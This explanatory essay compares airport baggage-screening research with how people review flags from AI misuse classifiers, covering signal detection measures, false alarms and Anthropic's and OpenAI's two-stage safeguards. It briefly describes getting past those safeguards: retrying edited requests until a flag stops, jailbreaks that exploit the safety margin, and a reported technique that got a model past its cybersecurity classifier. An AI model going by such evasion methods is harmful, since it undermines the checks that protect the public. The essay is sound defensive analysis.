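# What baggage screening research teaches about human override of AI misuse classifiers

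## How airports and AI companies handle a suspicious item

A misuse classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for signs of harmful use, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A flag from the classifier usually leads the model to decline to answer, a weaker model to answer instead, or the company to review the user's account. Many flagged users mean no harm, so a person or another system has to decide which flags to uphold. A decision that differs from the classifier's result is called an override.

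Airports have run a similar operation for decades. Machines raise alarms on bags, officers called screeners decide what to do about them, and psychologists have studied how often the screeners are right and what makes them miss things. AI companies started only recently and could learn from this research. How much it helps them depends on how similar the two jobs are, and the easiest way to compare them is to follow one bag and one request from start to finish.

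### A bag at the checkpoint

A cabin bag holding a laptop, some clothes and a large block of cheese passes through an X-ray machine. At many checkpoints, software then examines the scan for explosives. It estimates properties such as density from the way each region absorbs X-rays, compares them with those of known explosives, and draws a frame around any region that comes close. Some dense foods have similar properties, and here the cheese sets off the alarm.

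A screener then searches the image and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless or might contain a prohibited item (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). The alarm helps with only part of this, since software built to find explosives does not flag knives. Under some procedures, every bag with an alarm goes on to a further check. Others allow on-screen alarm resolution, in which the screener studies the framed region and can release the bag if the item is recognisably harmless, such as cheese.

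A bag that the screener does not clear goes to secondary search. This typically means explosive trace detection, in which an officer swabs the bag and a machine analyses the swab for residues, and a search by hand. Unlike the earlier steps, secondary search yields new evidence. A screener who clears an alarm on the screen works from the same scan as the software and can only interpret it better or worse, while an officer who opens the bag can see that the item is cheese. The bag stays off the aircraft until the officer decides, so a slow decision causes delay and a longer queue but puts nothing dangerous on board.

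### A request to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could help an attacker do serious damage, so it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop Fable from responding. Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November, with the same basic safeguards.

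Suppose a graduate student asks Fable for help with a virus culture needed for a vaccine project. Classifiers run on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the student never typed can trigger a flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report issued with the model, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. Then a separate language model, trained as a classifier, decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. The safeguards also check Fable's answers and can block a reply halfway through.

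Anthropic trains the classifier using a constitution, a set of rules that separate the content it should catch from the content it should let through. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, about the values it wants Claude to have.) *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision of these rules in summer 2026. Staff rewrote them to specify in detail which benign uses to exempt, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then verified that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research content, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

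The constitution also defines what counts as a mistake. Anthropic withholds virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable's general users, so by its definition the classifier works correctly when it blocks the student's well-meant question about a virus. Likewise, a screener who finds a penknife has done the job, even if the passenger packed it for a picnic. Anthropic also blocks a band of content that it considers very likely benign, which it calls a safety margin. Any figure for false alarms therefore depends on whether a false alarm means blocking something the rules allow or blocking someone whose purpose is harmless. The two counts differ far more for requests than for bags, because baggage rules prohibit objects, while misuse depends on what a person intends to do.

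When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system usually re-runs it on a less capable model instead of refusing, a step known as a fallback. At launch, every fallback went to Claude Opus 4.8. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity flags led to Opus 4.8 and biology flags to the newer Opus 5. The student sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Some requests still end in a refusal because the Opus models have their own safeguards. For a narrow set of higher-risk requests, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes either a further fallback or a direct block. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to configure fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request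 stops.

The student still gets an answer after a false alarm, perhaps a good one. Airports have no close equivalent, because a bag is either allowed to fly or not. A false alarm from the classifier therefore does less harm than one at an airport, and there is less reason to override it in a hurry.

The student has several options next, and none of them overrides the classifier. The student can switch back to Fable, but the classifier may fire again while the original request remains in the conversation. Editing the message and retrying often helps, but the classifier is then evaluating a different text. The student can also report a wrong block, which may help narrow the classifier later. An attacker can also edit and retry, like a passenger allowed to repack a bag and rejoin the queue until the alarm stops. This is part of why Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block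 before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

People become involved only after this point, and they mostly review accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to catch attacks that a user spreads over many requests. It is also preparing a version of the monitoring that runs on data in a business customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method for finding such patterns in computer use and cybersecurity, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account. An automated influence campaign, for example, may be recognisable only when its steps are viewed together.

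*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. A short instruction after each response prompts Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier's judgments served as the standard, so the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

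Anthropic may warn the user, suspend the account or close it, depending on what its monitoring finds. A banned user can log in and file an appeal, which Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones, or roughly one success in every nine or ten appeals. The January edition (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes, or about one in thirty. Neither ratio is a reliable measure of the classifiers' error rate, because the bans also cover people in unsupported countries and breaches of the terms of service, and the roughly 96% of banned users who did not appeal may differ a good deal from those who did.

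### The same request at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar system, with one step that more closely resembles airport screening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers for all conversations. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, the safety reasoner, then assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's internal activations as it generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text shown to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then ends the answer if the check confirms the harm and resumes it otherwise.

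That pause is like holding a bag on the belt, and resuming is like clearing the bag, because it lets a flagged item through. At both companies, a second model decides whether to override the first alarm before it has consequences, as a human screener does at an airport.

OpenAI's staff also step in at the account level. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described a process of blocking the response, then reviewing it automatically, then having a person review it when needed, with accounts suspended for misuse and egregious cases reported to the police. The Astra card adds milder measures. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, or prompt its owner to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a field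 where defenders and attackers make similar requests.

### Hits, misses and the worth of a flag

Decisions about suspicious bags and suspicious AI requests can be described in the same terms. These terms come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. A yes-or-no judgement about a possible danger has four outcomes.

| Outcome | At the checkpoint | At an AI service |
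|---|---|---|
| Hit | An alarm on a bag with a prohibited item | A flag on a harmful request |
| Miss | No alarm on a bag with a prohibited item | No flag on a harmful request |
| False alarm | An alarm on a harmless bag | A flag on a harmless request |
| Correct pass | No alarm on a harmless bag | No flag on a harmless request |

The hit rate, h, is the share of dangerous items that the machine flags, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The same two rates can describe a screener or a human reviewer. Neither rate means much alone, because a screener who sent every bag to secondary search would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

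The theory therefore separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells dangerous from harmless. The criterion is how much evidence the judge demands before saying "dangerous". Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together and leaves sensitivity where it was. (The usual words are a trap here. In signal detection a "liberal" judge says "dangerous" readily, whereas Anthropic, which tuned Fable's classifiers to catch a great deal, calls that tuning conservative.) The common measure of sensitivity is

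d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The formula assumes that the evidence for harmless items and the evidence for dangerous ones form two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres.

A test in the Astra card shows why the separation is useful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent harmful and benign biology requests to the safeguarded model. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. The hit rate therefore rose by about 17 points and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.7%, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 for the old model and 2.6 for the new one. On that measure, the new safeguards refused more readily but were no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

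But the measure itself may be wrong. Sterchi and colleagues tested it on professional screeners. In their first experiment 31 screeners judged 128 simulated X-ray images, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item, first under one instruction and then under another: decide as usual, or call a bag suspicious more readily. A sound measure of sensitivity should have stayed put. Instead d′ fell when the screeners became more liberal. Eye-tracking indicated that the instruction had changed what they decided, and had not changed how well they searched. The likely reason for the fall in d′ is that prohibited items vary. Some are easy to see and some very hard, so the evidence for dangerous bags spreads more widely than the evidence for harmless ones. An alternative measure allows for this:

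d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(h) − s·z(f)]

Here s is the spread for harmless items divided by the spread for dangerous ones. In the first experiment, d_a held steady when s was set to 0.6. In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence, and their ratings gave an s of 0.5. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s at 0.5 alongside d′.

With SecureBio's figures and s set to 0.5, d_a is about 2.0 for the old model and 2.3 for the new one, so the new safeguards now look better at the task. Neither answer is reliable, because the value of s comes from people screening bags, and SecureBio's count mixes outright blocks with vague replies that a panel of models graded as refusals. A safeguard that catches more harmful requests has not necessarily become better at telling them from harmless ones, and a single pair of rates often cannot show whether it has.

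None of these quantities depends directly on how common danger is. That is prevalence, p, the share of all items that are dangerous, and a reviewer facing a flag needs it. Out of N items, pN are dangerous and the machine flags hpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. The share of flags that are correct, the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore

PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

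Zhang and colleagues report that their system flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, the system would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones in a million, so the PPV, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 7%. The prevalence here is invented, but a reviewer needs some estimate of it to judge how likely a flag is to be correct.

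Compliance is how far a screener acts on the machine's alarms, and reliance is how far the screener relaxes when the machine raises no alarm. A screener who sends every bag the machine frames to be searched complies fully, and one who barely glances at bags without a frame relies heavily. In principle, a second model can have the same tendencies. Anthropic's cybersecurity check combines the classifier's output with the probe's, so its second assessment is not wholly independent of the first.

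### What an override can cover

The word "override" covers decisions that differ greatly in scope. The narrowest clears one item, as when a screener recognises cheese or OpenAI's second check lets the text resume. If that decision is wrong, one dangerous item gets through, but the same machine checks the next one with the same settings.

A reviewer can also clear a person or an account. Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. The reviewer usually has more evidence in these cases, because they can consider a history as well as a single request. The stakes are also higher, because an attacker who gets an account back can keep using it, although the classifiers still check each new request.

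The widest form of override exempts a class of users in advance. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but differ in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic relaxes on Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. Airports similarly let registered travellers use a lane with lighter checks. Strictly speaking, nobody overrides a flag in these cases, because the system never raises one within the exempted area. Mistakes are therefore harder to notice afterwards than when a screener wrongly clears a bag, which leaves a record of the alarm and of who dismissed it. Trusted access can still include checks, and OpenAI continues to monitor its vetted users and block the most dangerous kinds of help.

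These decisions differ in their evidence as well as their reach. The screener looking at cheese relies on the image. An exemption for a vaccine laboratory relies on facts that no request contains, such as who the researchers are and what their work is for. A clearance based on such facts is called a contextual override. It can correct mistakes the classifier has no way to avoid, since the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone who plans to hurt people. But it can also be badly wrong, because a claim about context is easy to type and often hard to check.

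All of these overrides remove a flag. An override can also add one where the machine found nothing, as when a screener spots a knife that the explosives software was never built to find. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff do this when they compare account activity with outside reports and find abuse that the existing detection systems might miss. A wrongly added flag delays a harmless person or, at worst, loses them their account, while a wrongly cleared one lets the danger through. Someone who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other, so if a company reports only how often its reviewers disagree with the machine, readers can't distinguish the two kinds of override.

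An override improves the outcome if it spares harmless users from false alarms without letting more harm through, or if it stops enough additional harm to justify the extra false alarms. It is not yet settled which overrides do this, who should make them, and on what evidence.

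## False alarms and the worth of a flag

Before overriding a flag, a reviewer needs to know how often flags of that kind are correct. For many misuse classifiers, even good ones, probably few flags are correct. Dangerous requests are so uncommon that a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

### One million requests

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags 90 of the dangerous requests and misses 10. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The reviewers' queue holds about 5,090 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the PPV is about 1.8%. On average, a reviewer would go through 57 flags to find one dangerous request.

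This classifier reaches the right verdict on 99.5% of all requests, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless when danger is this rare.

The table below changes one rate at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
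| False alarm rate halves, to 0.25% | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| False alarm rate falls tenfold, to 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Prevalence rises tenfold, to 1,000 in a million | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |

Perfect detection barely changes the PPV, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it more than eightfold. The reason is easier to see with the formula for PPV rewritten as odds:

correct flags / false flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [h / f]

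The first bracket holds the odds that a request is dangerous before the classifier examines it, here 1 to 9,999. The second is the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds, here 0.9 divided by 0.005, or 180. The hit rate is already 90%, so raising it to 100% would increase the multiplier by only a ninth. The false alarm rate has much more room to improve. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 0.5% to about 0.009%, a reduction by a factor of about 55.

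The false alarm rate doesn't necessarily matter more overall. Raising the hit rate to 100% stops ten more dangerous requests, while cutting false alarms stops none. PPV measures only how likely a flag is to be correct, so a company can raise it while letting more dangerous requests through.

The easiest way to cut false alarms is to make the criterion stricter, but this also lowers the hit rate. If the scores of dangerous and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal spread, as d′ assumes, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce the hit rate from 90% to about 71%. The queue would have 4,500 fewer false flags and the PPV would rise to about 12%, but 19 more dangerous requests would go unflagged. With the unequal spread that Sterchi and colleagues recommend for X-ray screening, about 8 more would go unflagged. Cutting false alarms without missing more dangerous requests would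 require a classifier that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones.

A company can change prevalence by choosing which requests a classifier examines. The two-stage checks at Anthropic and OpenAI work this way. Suppose a second classifier, with the same two rates, examined only the 5,090 flagged requests. If its mistakes were independent of the first classifier's, it would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and only 25 of the 5,000 false ones, for a PPV of 76%. The real gain is smaller because two models reading the same text will often mistake the same harmless requests for attacks. A human reviewer is also a second stage, and one who sees only the flagged text will also add less than this calculation suggests.

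### False alarms in checked baggage

American airports faced this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when a new law required them to scan every checked bag for explosives by the end of 2002. Most installed scanners based on computed tomography, the technique used in medical CT scans. A committee of the U.S. National Research Council met in 2008 and 2009 to study the resulting false alarms. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was responsible for the screening, had prioritized detection and so had to accept a high rate of false alarms. It knew that the rate could be much higher in airports than in certification tests, but judged it more important to scan every bag.

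The agency estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year. Most of that paid for staff time, since someone has to inspect every bag that sets off an alarm, and some paid for inspection rooms and for tracking bags to and from them. The committee also worried that staff who were busy resolving false alarms couldn't look for other threats. The scanners searched only for certain explosives, and the committee thought that fewer false alarms would make it possible to detect more materials. A high false alarm rate can therefore limit what a safeguard covers, because screening for each new kind of danger adds false alarms for staff who are already at capacity.

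The committee separated two sources of false alarms. The scanner cannot fully read some bags, for example because they contain a solid object that X-rays cannot penetrate or extend outside the scanned area. These bags go straight to the inspection room. Other bags contain something harmless that the software mistakes for an explosive, or several harmless things that it merges into one suspicious object. Better software helps with these mistakes but does little for bags the scanner cannot read. The scanners recorded data on alarms and their causes, but nobody collected or analysed the data comprehensively, and the committee could not establish what share of bags fell into each group.

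AI companies have a similar reason to sort their false flags by cause. Some false flags fall on requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of its safety margin. Fixing these, if they need fixing, means changing the policy. When a classifier flags a request that the rules plainly allow, it needs better training. If reviewers clear both kinds and record only "false alarm", nobody can tell which problem is growing.

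The committee also raised the possibility that after so many false alarms, screeners come to expect a harmless cause and may fail to recognise a real threat. The studies it cited for this were about rare targets in general, not alarms.

### Screeners who ignore true alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested how 122 professional airport screeners respond to such alarms. The screeners searched simulated X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, joined by wires, and screeners learn in training to recognise these parts. A bare explosive is the charge alone, which someone could connect to the other parts after the checkpoint. It often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

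Simulated software drew red frames around regions that might contain explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag needed secondary search. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss security research centre CASRA, details the three versions of the software that the experiment compared. One imitated the machines then in use at checkpoints. Another had a stricter threshold, to keep false alarms low. The "risk-based" version imitated a current machine that airports switch on for only a quarter of bags, so it had about a quarter as many hits and false alarms. In the table, d′ is calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

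| Software | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | PPV | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | .3 | 28% |
| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | .5 | 48% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | .3 | 32% |

The software made little difference when screeners could find the threat on their own. They found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs in every condition, including the one where the software caught only about a fifth of them. Bare explosives were much harder to see. Screeners were less confident about these, and the two versions of the software with the higher d′ helped a great deal.

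Even so, screeners using the state-of-the-art software ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. Sending every alarm to secondary search would have caught more of these explosives than the screeners and the software did together. The screeners also cleared most of the false alarms, which is the purpose of on-screen resolution. Their own false alarm rate was only slightly higher than without the software, and it was similar for all three versions, although one version produced four times as many false alarms as the others.

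Hügli and colleagues interpret the ignored alarms as a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms stop acting on true ones. The table supports one part of this quite well, since compliance followed the PPV and not the number of false alarms. The risk-based software raised few false alarms, but most of its alarms were wrong, and screeners followed it about as rarely as they followed the software with a 20% false alarm rate.

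Whether it is rational to ignore alarms that are usually wrong depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes were equally bad, a screener with nothing to go on but an alarm with a PPV of .3 could ignore every alarm and be right 70% of the time. Following a random 30% of the alarms, to match the PPV, would be right only 58% of the time. But missing a bomb is far worse than swabbing a harmless bag. If three alarms in ten really meant explosives, an airport should search every flagged bag, and a screener who ignored those alarms because most are false would be making a serious mistake. The choice may look different to the screener, because a needless search holds up the queue today and a real bomb will almost certainly never come.

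There is also evidence that the screeners were judging the alarms rather than simply ignoring them. They followed true alarms more often than false ones, so, as CASRA notes, they cannot have been ignoring alarms at random. Perfect screeners would also show compliance close to the PPV, because they would uphold the 30% of alarms that were true and clear the rest.

This makes the rise in compliance from 28% to 48% harder to interpret. A hypothetical screener who always follows 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones would follow 28% of all alarms at a PPV of .3 and 40% at a PPV of .5, because more of the alarms are true. A good part of the rise could therefore have occurred without any change in screeners' trust, but probably not all of it. For fixed rates to produce both 28% and 48%, screeners would have to follow nearly every true alarm and almost no false ones, and they plainly did not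 do that with bare explosives.

There is a second possible explanation for the ignored alarms on bare explosives. A screener may examine the framed region, see what looks like food, and clear it in good faith. Screeners could make this mistake without any experience of false alarms, by trusting their own eyes too much on a task that people do badly by eye. This would also fit the finding that they followed alarms on complete bombs more often. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. Fewer false alarms should restore trust in the machine, while a screener who cannot tell an explosive from food by eye needs a swab test for explosives. Hügli and colleagues recommend that when the PPV is below .5, operators be given clear instructions on how to respond to alarms, which would help in either case.

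The PPVs in the experiment were also higher than they would be at a real checkpoint. Its rates imply that roughly 8 or 9% of the images contained explosives. At a real checkpoint the share is about 1 or 2%, including the fake threats that airports insert to test their staff. At those rates the state-of-the-art software would have a PPV of only 4 to 8%, and without the fake threats it would be practically zero. CASRA reports that newer machines do better, with hit rates above 80% and false alarm rates below 10%, but warns that PPV can stay low even when a machine is very reliable.

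The experiment compared flags that were right half the time with flags that were right about a third of the time, whereas flags in the AI example above are right one time in 57. That is too far outside the tested range to estimate a compliance rate from the experiment, but reviewers would probably trust such flags even less. A reviewer who cleared every flag without looking would be right more than 98% of the time, so a manager who checked a small sample of the decisions would probably find nothing wrong.

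Positive predictive value (PPV) is calculated the same way for AI classifiers as for baggage screening. The cry-wolf effect, however, arises only where a person decides whether to act on a flag. When a flag on Fable triggers a fallback, no person weighs it, so nobody can get used to dismissing it. The effect is a risk for staff who review accounts and for business customers that take over the review of their own traffic. Where flags take effect automatically, false ones annoy users, who then press the company to loosen the classifier.

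### How Anthropic reduced Fable's false flags

Anthropic made much the same choice with Fable 5 as the TSA had made with its scanners. It launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked, and acknowledged that this would produce many false positives in the near term. It also blocked most chemistry requests at launch. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while staff refined the classifier. Launching first let everyone else use Fable for other work in the meantime.

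Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 stricter before loosening it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier Anthropic trained in response. It blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

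Anthropic had already made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, unlock only slightly more than the classifier would normally allow. With a wide margin, that extra material is still probably harmless. This complicates the case for overriding flags in the margin, because a reviewer who cleared them all would be right nearly every time but would also remove the buffer against minor jailbreaks. PPV counts these flags as false, at least if the standard is the user's intent, and does not measure the protection the margin provides.

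The large reductions came later in the summer, beginning with the August retraining that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the changes addressed a major complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were part of why users wanted to rely less on Claude.

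Neither percentage is purely a fall in mistakes. Fable 5.1 may search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked, although requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it or scan compiled programs for weaknesses still go to an Opus model. Some of the 60% therefore comes from a changed rule, just as an airport that stopped confiscating penknives would report fewer interventions even if its screeners had not improved. Anthropic describes the 60% as a fall in false positives in one place and as a fall in interventions in another. These quantities are the same only if every intervention was a mistake.

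The 85% figure is similarly ambiguous. In August it referred to the drop in all biology fallbacks, but in the September announcement it referred to the drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign questions about medicine and elementary biology. If the classifier also catches many requests from professional biologists, which Anthropic still intends to block, the two figures should differ.

Above all, neither announcement gives a miss rate, and without one, an 85% cut in flags doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests. In the example, that cut would reduce the 5,090 flags to about 764. If all 90 correct flags survive, the PPV rises from 1.8% to about 12% and no more dangerous requests get through than before. If only 60 survive, the PPV still rises to about 8%, and reviewers and users would both notice the improvement, but 30 more dangerous requests get through.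 If the correct flags fall by 85% along with the false ones, the PPV stays the same and the classifier misses 86 of 100 dangerous requests.

The worst of these possibilities is unlikely. Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, and the system card for Fable 5.1 describes its cybersecurity safeguards as designed to block the same risky exchanges as before, apart from vulnerability discovery. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model complied with none of the single harmful cyberattack requests sent by an outside partner, some of which used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Stress tests of Fable 5.1 found no jailbreak of critical severity. But these results concern known kinds of attack under test conditions, and the statement that the biology classifier "generally" caught harmful requests doesn't include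 a rate. To tell whether the August retraining moved the threshold or made the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, a reader needs its hit rate before and after on the same set of harmful requests.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI came closer to reporting both sides of the trade-off in November 2026, when it offered vetted organisations a free classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms already find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified. The classifier is meant to find new images, which have no fingerprint on file. OpenAI (2026) published it with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it falls short.

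OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Whatever the PPV was before, it would then nearly double, because there would be about as many correct flags among 52% as many flags (1/0.52 ≈ 1.92). OpenAI also reports a roughly twofold improvement. People who review every flag would find about as much abuse in about half the time.

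This is a better result than a fall in flags alone, since it rules out that the classifier just became more reluctant to flag anything. The miss rate is still unknown, because "roughly the same number" compares the new tool only with the old one, and nobody knows how many abusive images in a stream of real uploads got past both.

The figures from early partners are harder to compare, because each partner measured something different. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a PPV for those flags only. The video company invideo AI reported that 25% of flagged cases led to a ban. That rate also depends on the company's rules for banning people, so its flags could be as accurate as fal's. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a hit rate for one type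 of material.

To estimate hit rates more broadly, the model card uses images whose status is already known. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier misses nearly four in ten abuse images of Black children and about one to two in ten of those in the other groups. Neither an overall hit rate nor any PPV would have shown this gap.

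Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards and may be doing no better. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes how engineers who choose a tool without knowing what it misses set its threshold wrongly and send their human reviewers to the wrong places. Careful review of the flags cannot make up for this, because a missed image never reaches the review queue.

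## Rare targets and sustained attention

A screener may miss a bomb because bombs are so rare that nobody expects one, or because the screener is tired after an hour at the screen. Psychologists study these problems separately. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The vigilance decrement is the decline in performance over time on a task. The two are easy to confuse at a checkpoint, where a long shift is also a long run of harmless bags. They need different remedies, because a break may help a tired screener but doesn't change how rare bombs are.

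According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, classic vigilance experiments also differ from medical image reading because their participants watched for brief signals, while an X-ray or a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) measured sustained attention and rare-target search in 141 students. Students who sustained their attention better in a 15-minute letter-watching task also tended to find more rare targets, but the correlation was only 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between students.

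### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect in 2005. In their simulated baggage search, the miss rate rose about fourfold when target prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Peltier and Becker found an effect at less extreme rarity, with students who searched for a T among similar letters. The students' hit rate minus their false alarm rate was 56% when half the displays contained a T and 40% when a tenth did.

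The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter, as well as how rare targets are overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Phone players have much less at stake than screeners, but no laboratory could collect enough searches to study targets this rare.

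Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better in the fourth set and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when banned objects were rare again.

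Part of the explanation is a shift in criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people became less willing to report a target as targets became rarer, so both hits and false alarms fell. The reverse happens when nearly every bag holds a target. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% prevalence led to more false alarms.

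Up to a point, this is what a sensible judge would do. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a judge should say "dangerous" when

L > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Here L is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the item were dangerous than if it were harmless, and p is prevalence. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the first bracket rises from 1 to 99, so if both mistakes were equally bad, the judge should require an L 99 times as high. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so the second bracket should bring the threshold back down. People respond to what is at stake, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reported that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

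People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Donnelly and colleagues report that searchers look at fewer objects, and so may never look at the target. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students who took longer to decide that a display held no target tended to find more of the rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79. But searching longer isn't enough, because people are also slower to recognise a rare target once they look at it, and more likely not to recognise it at all.

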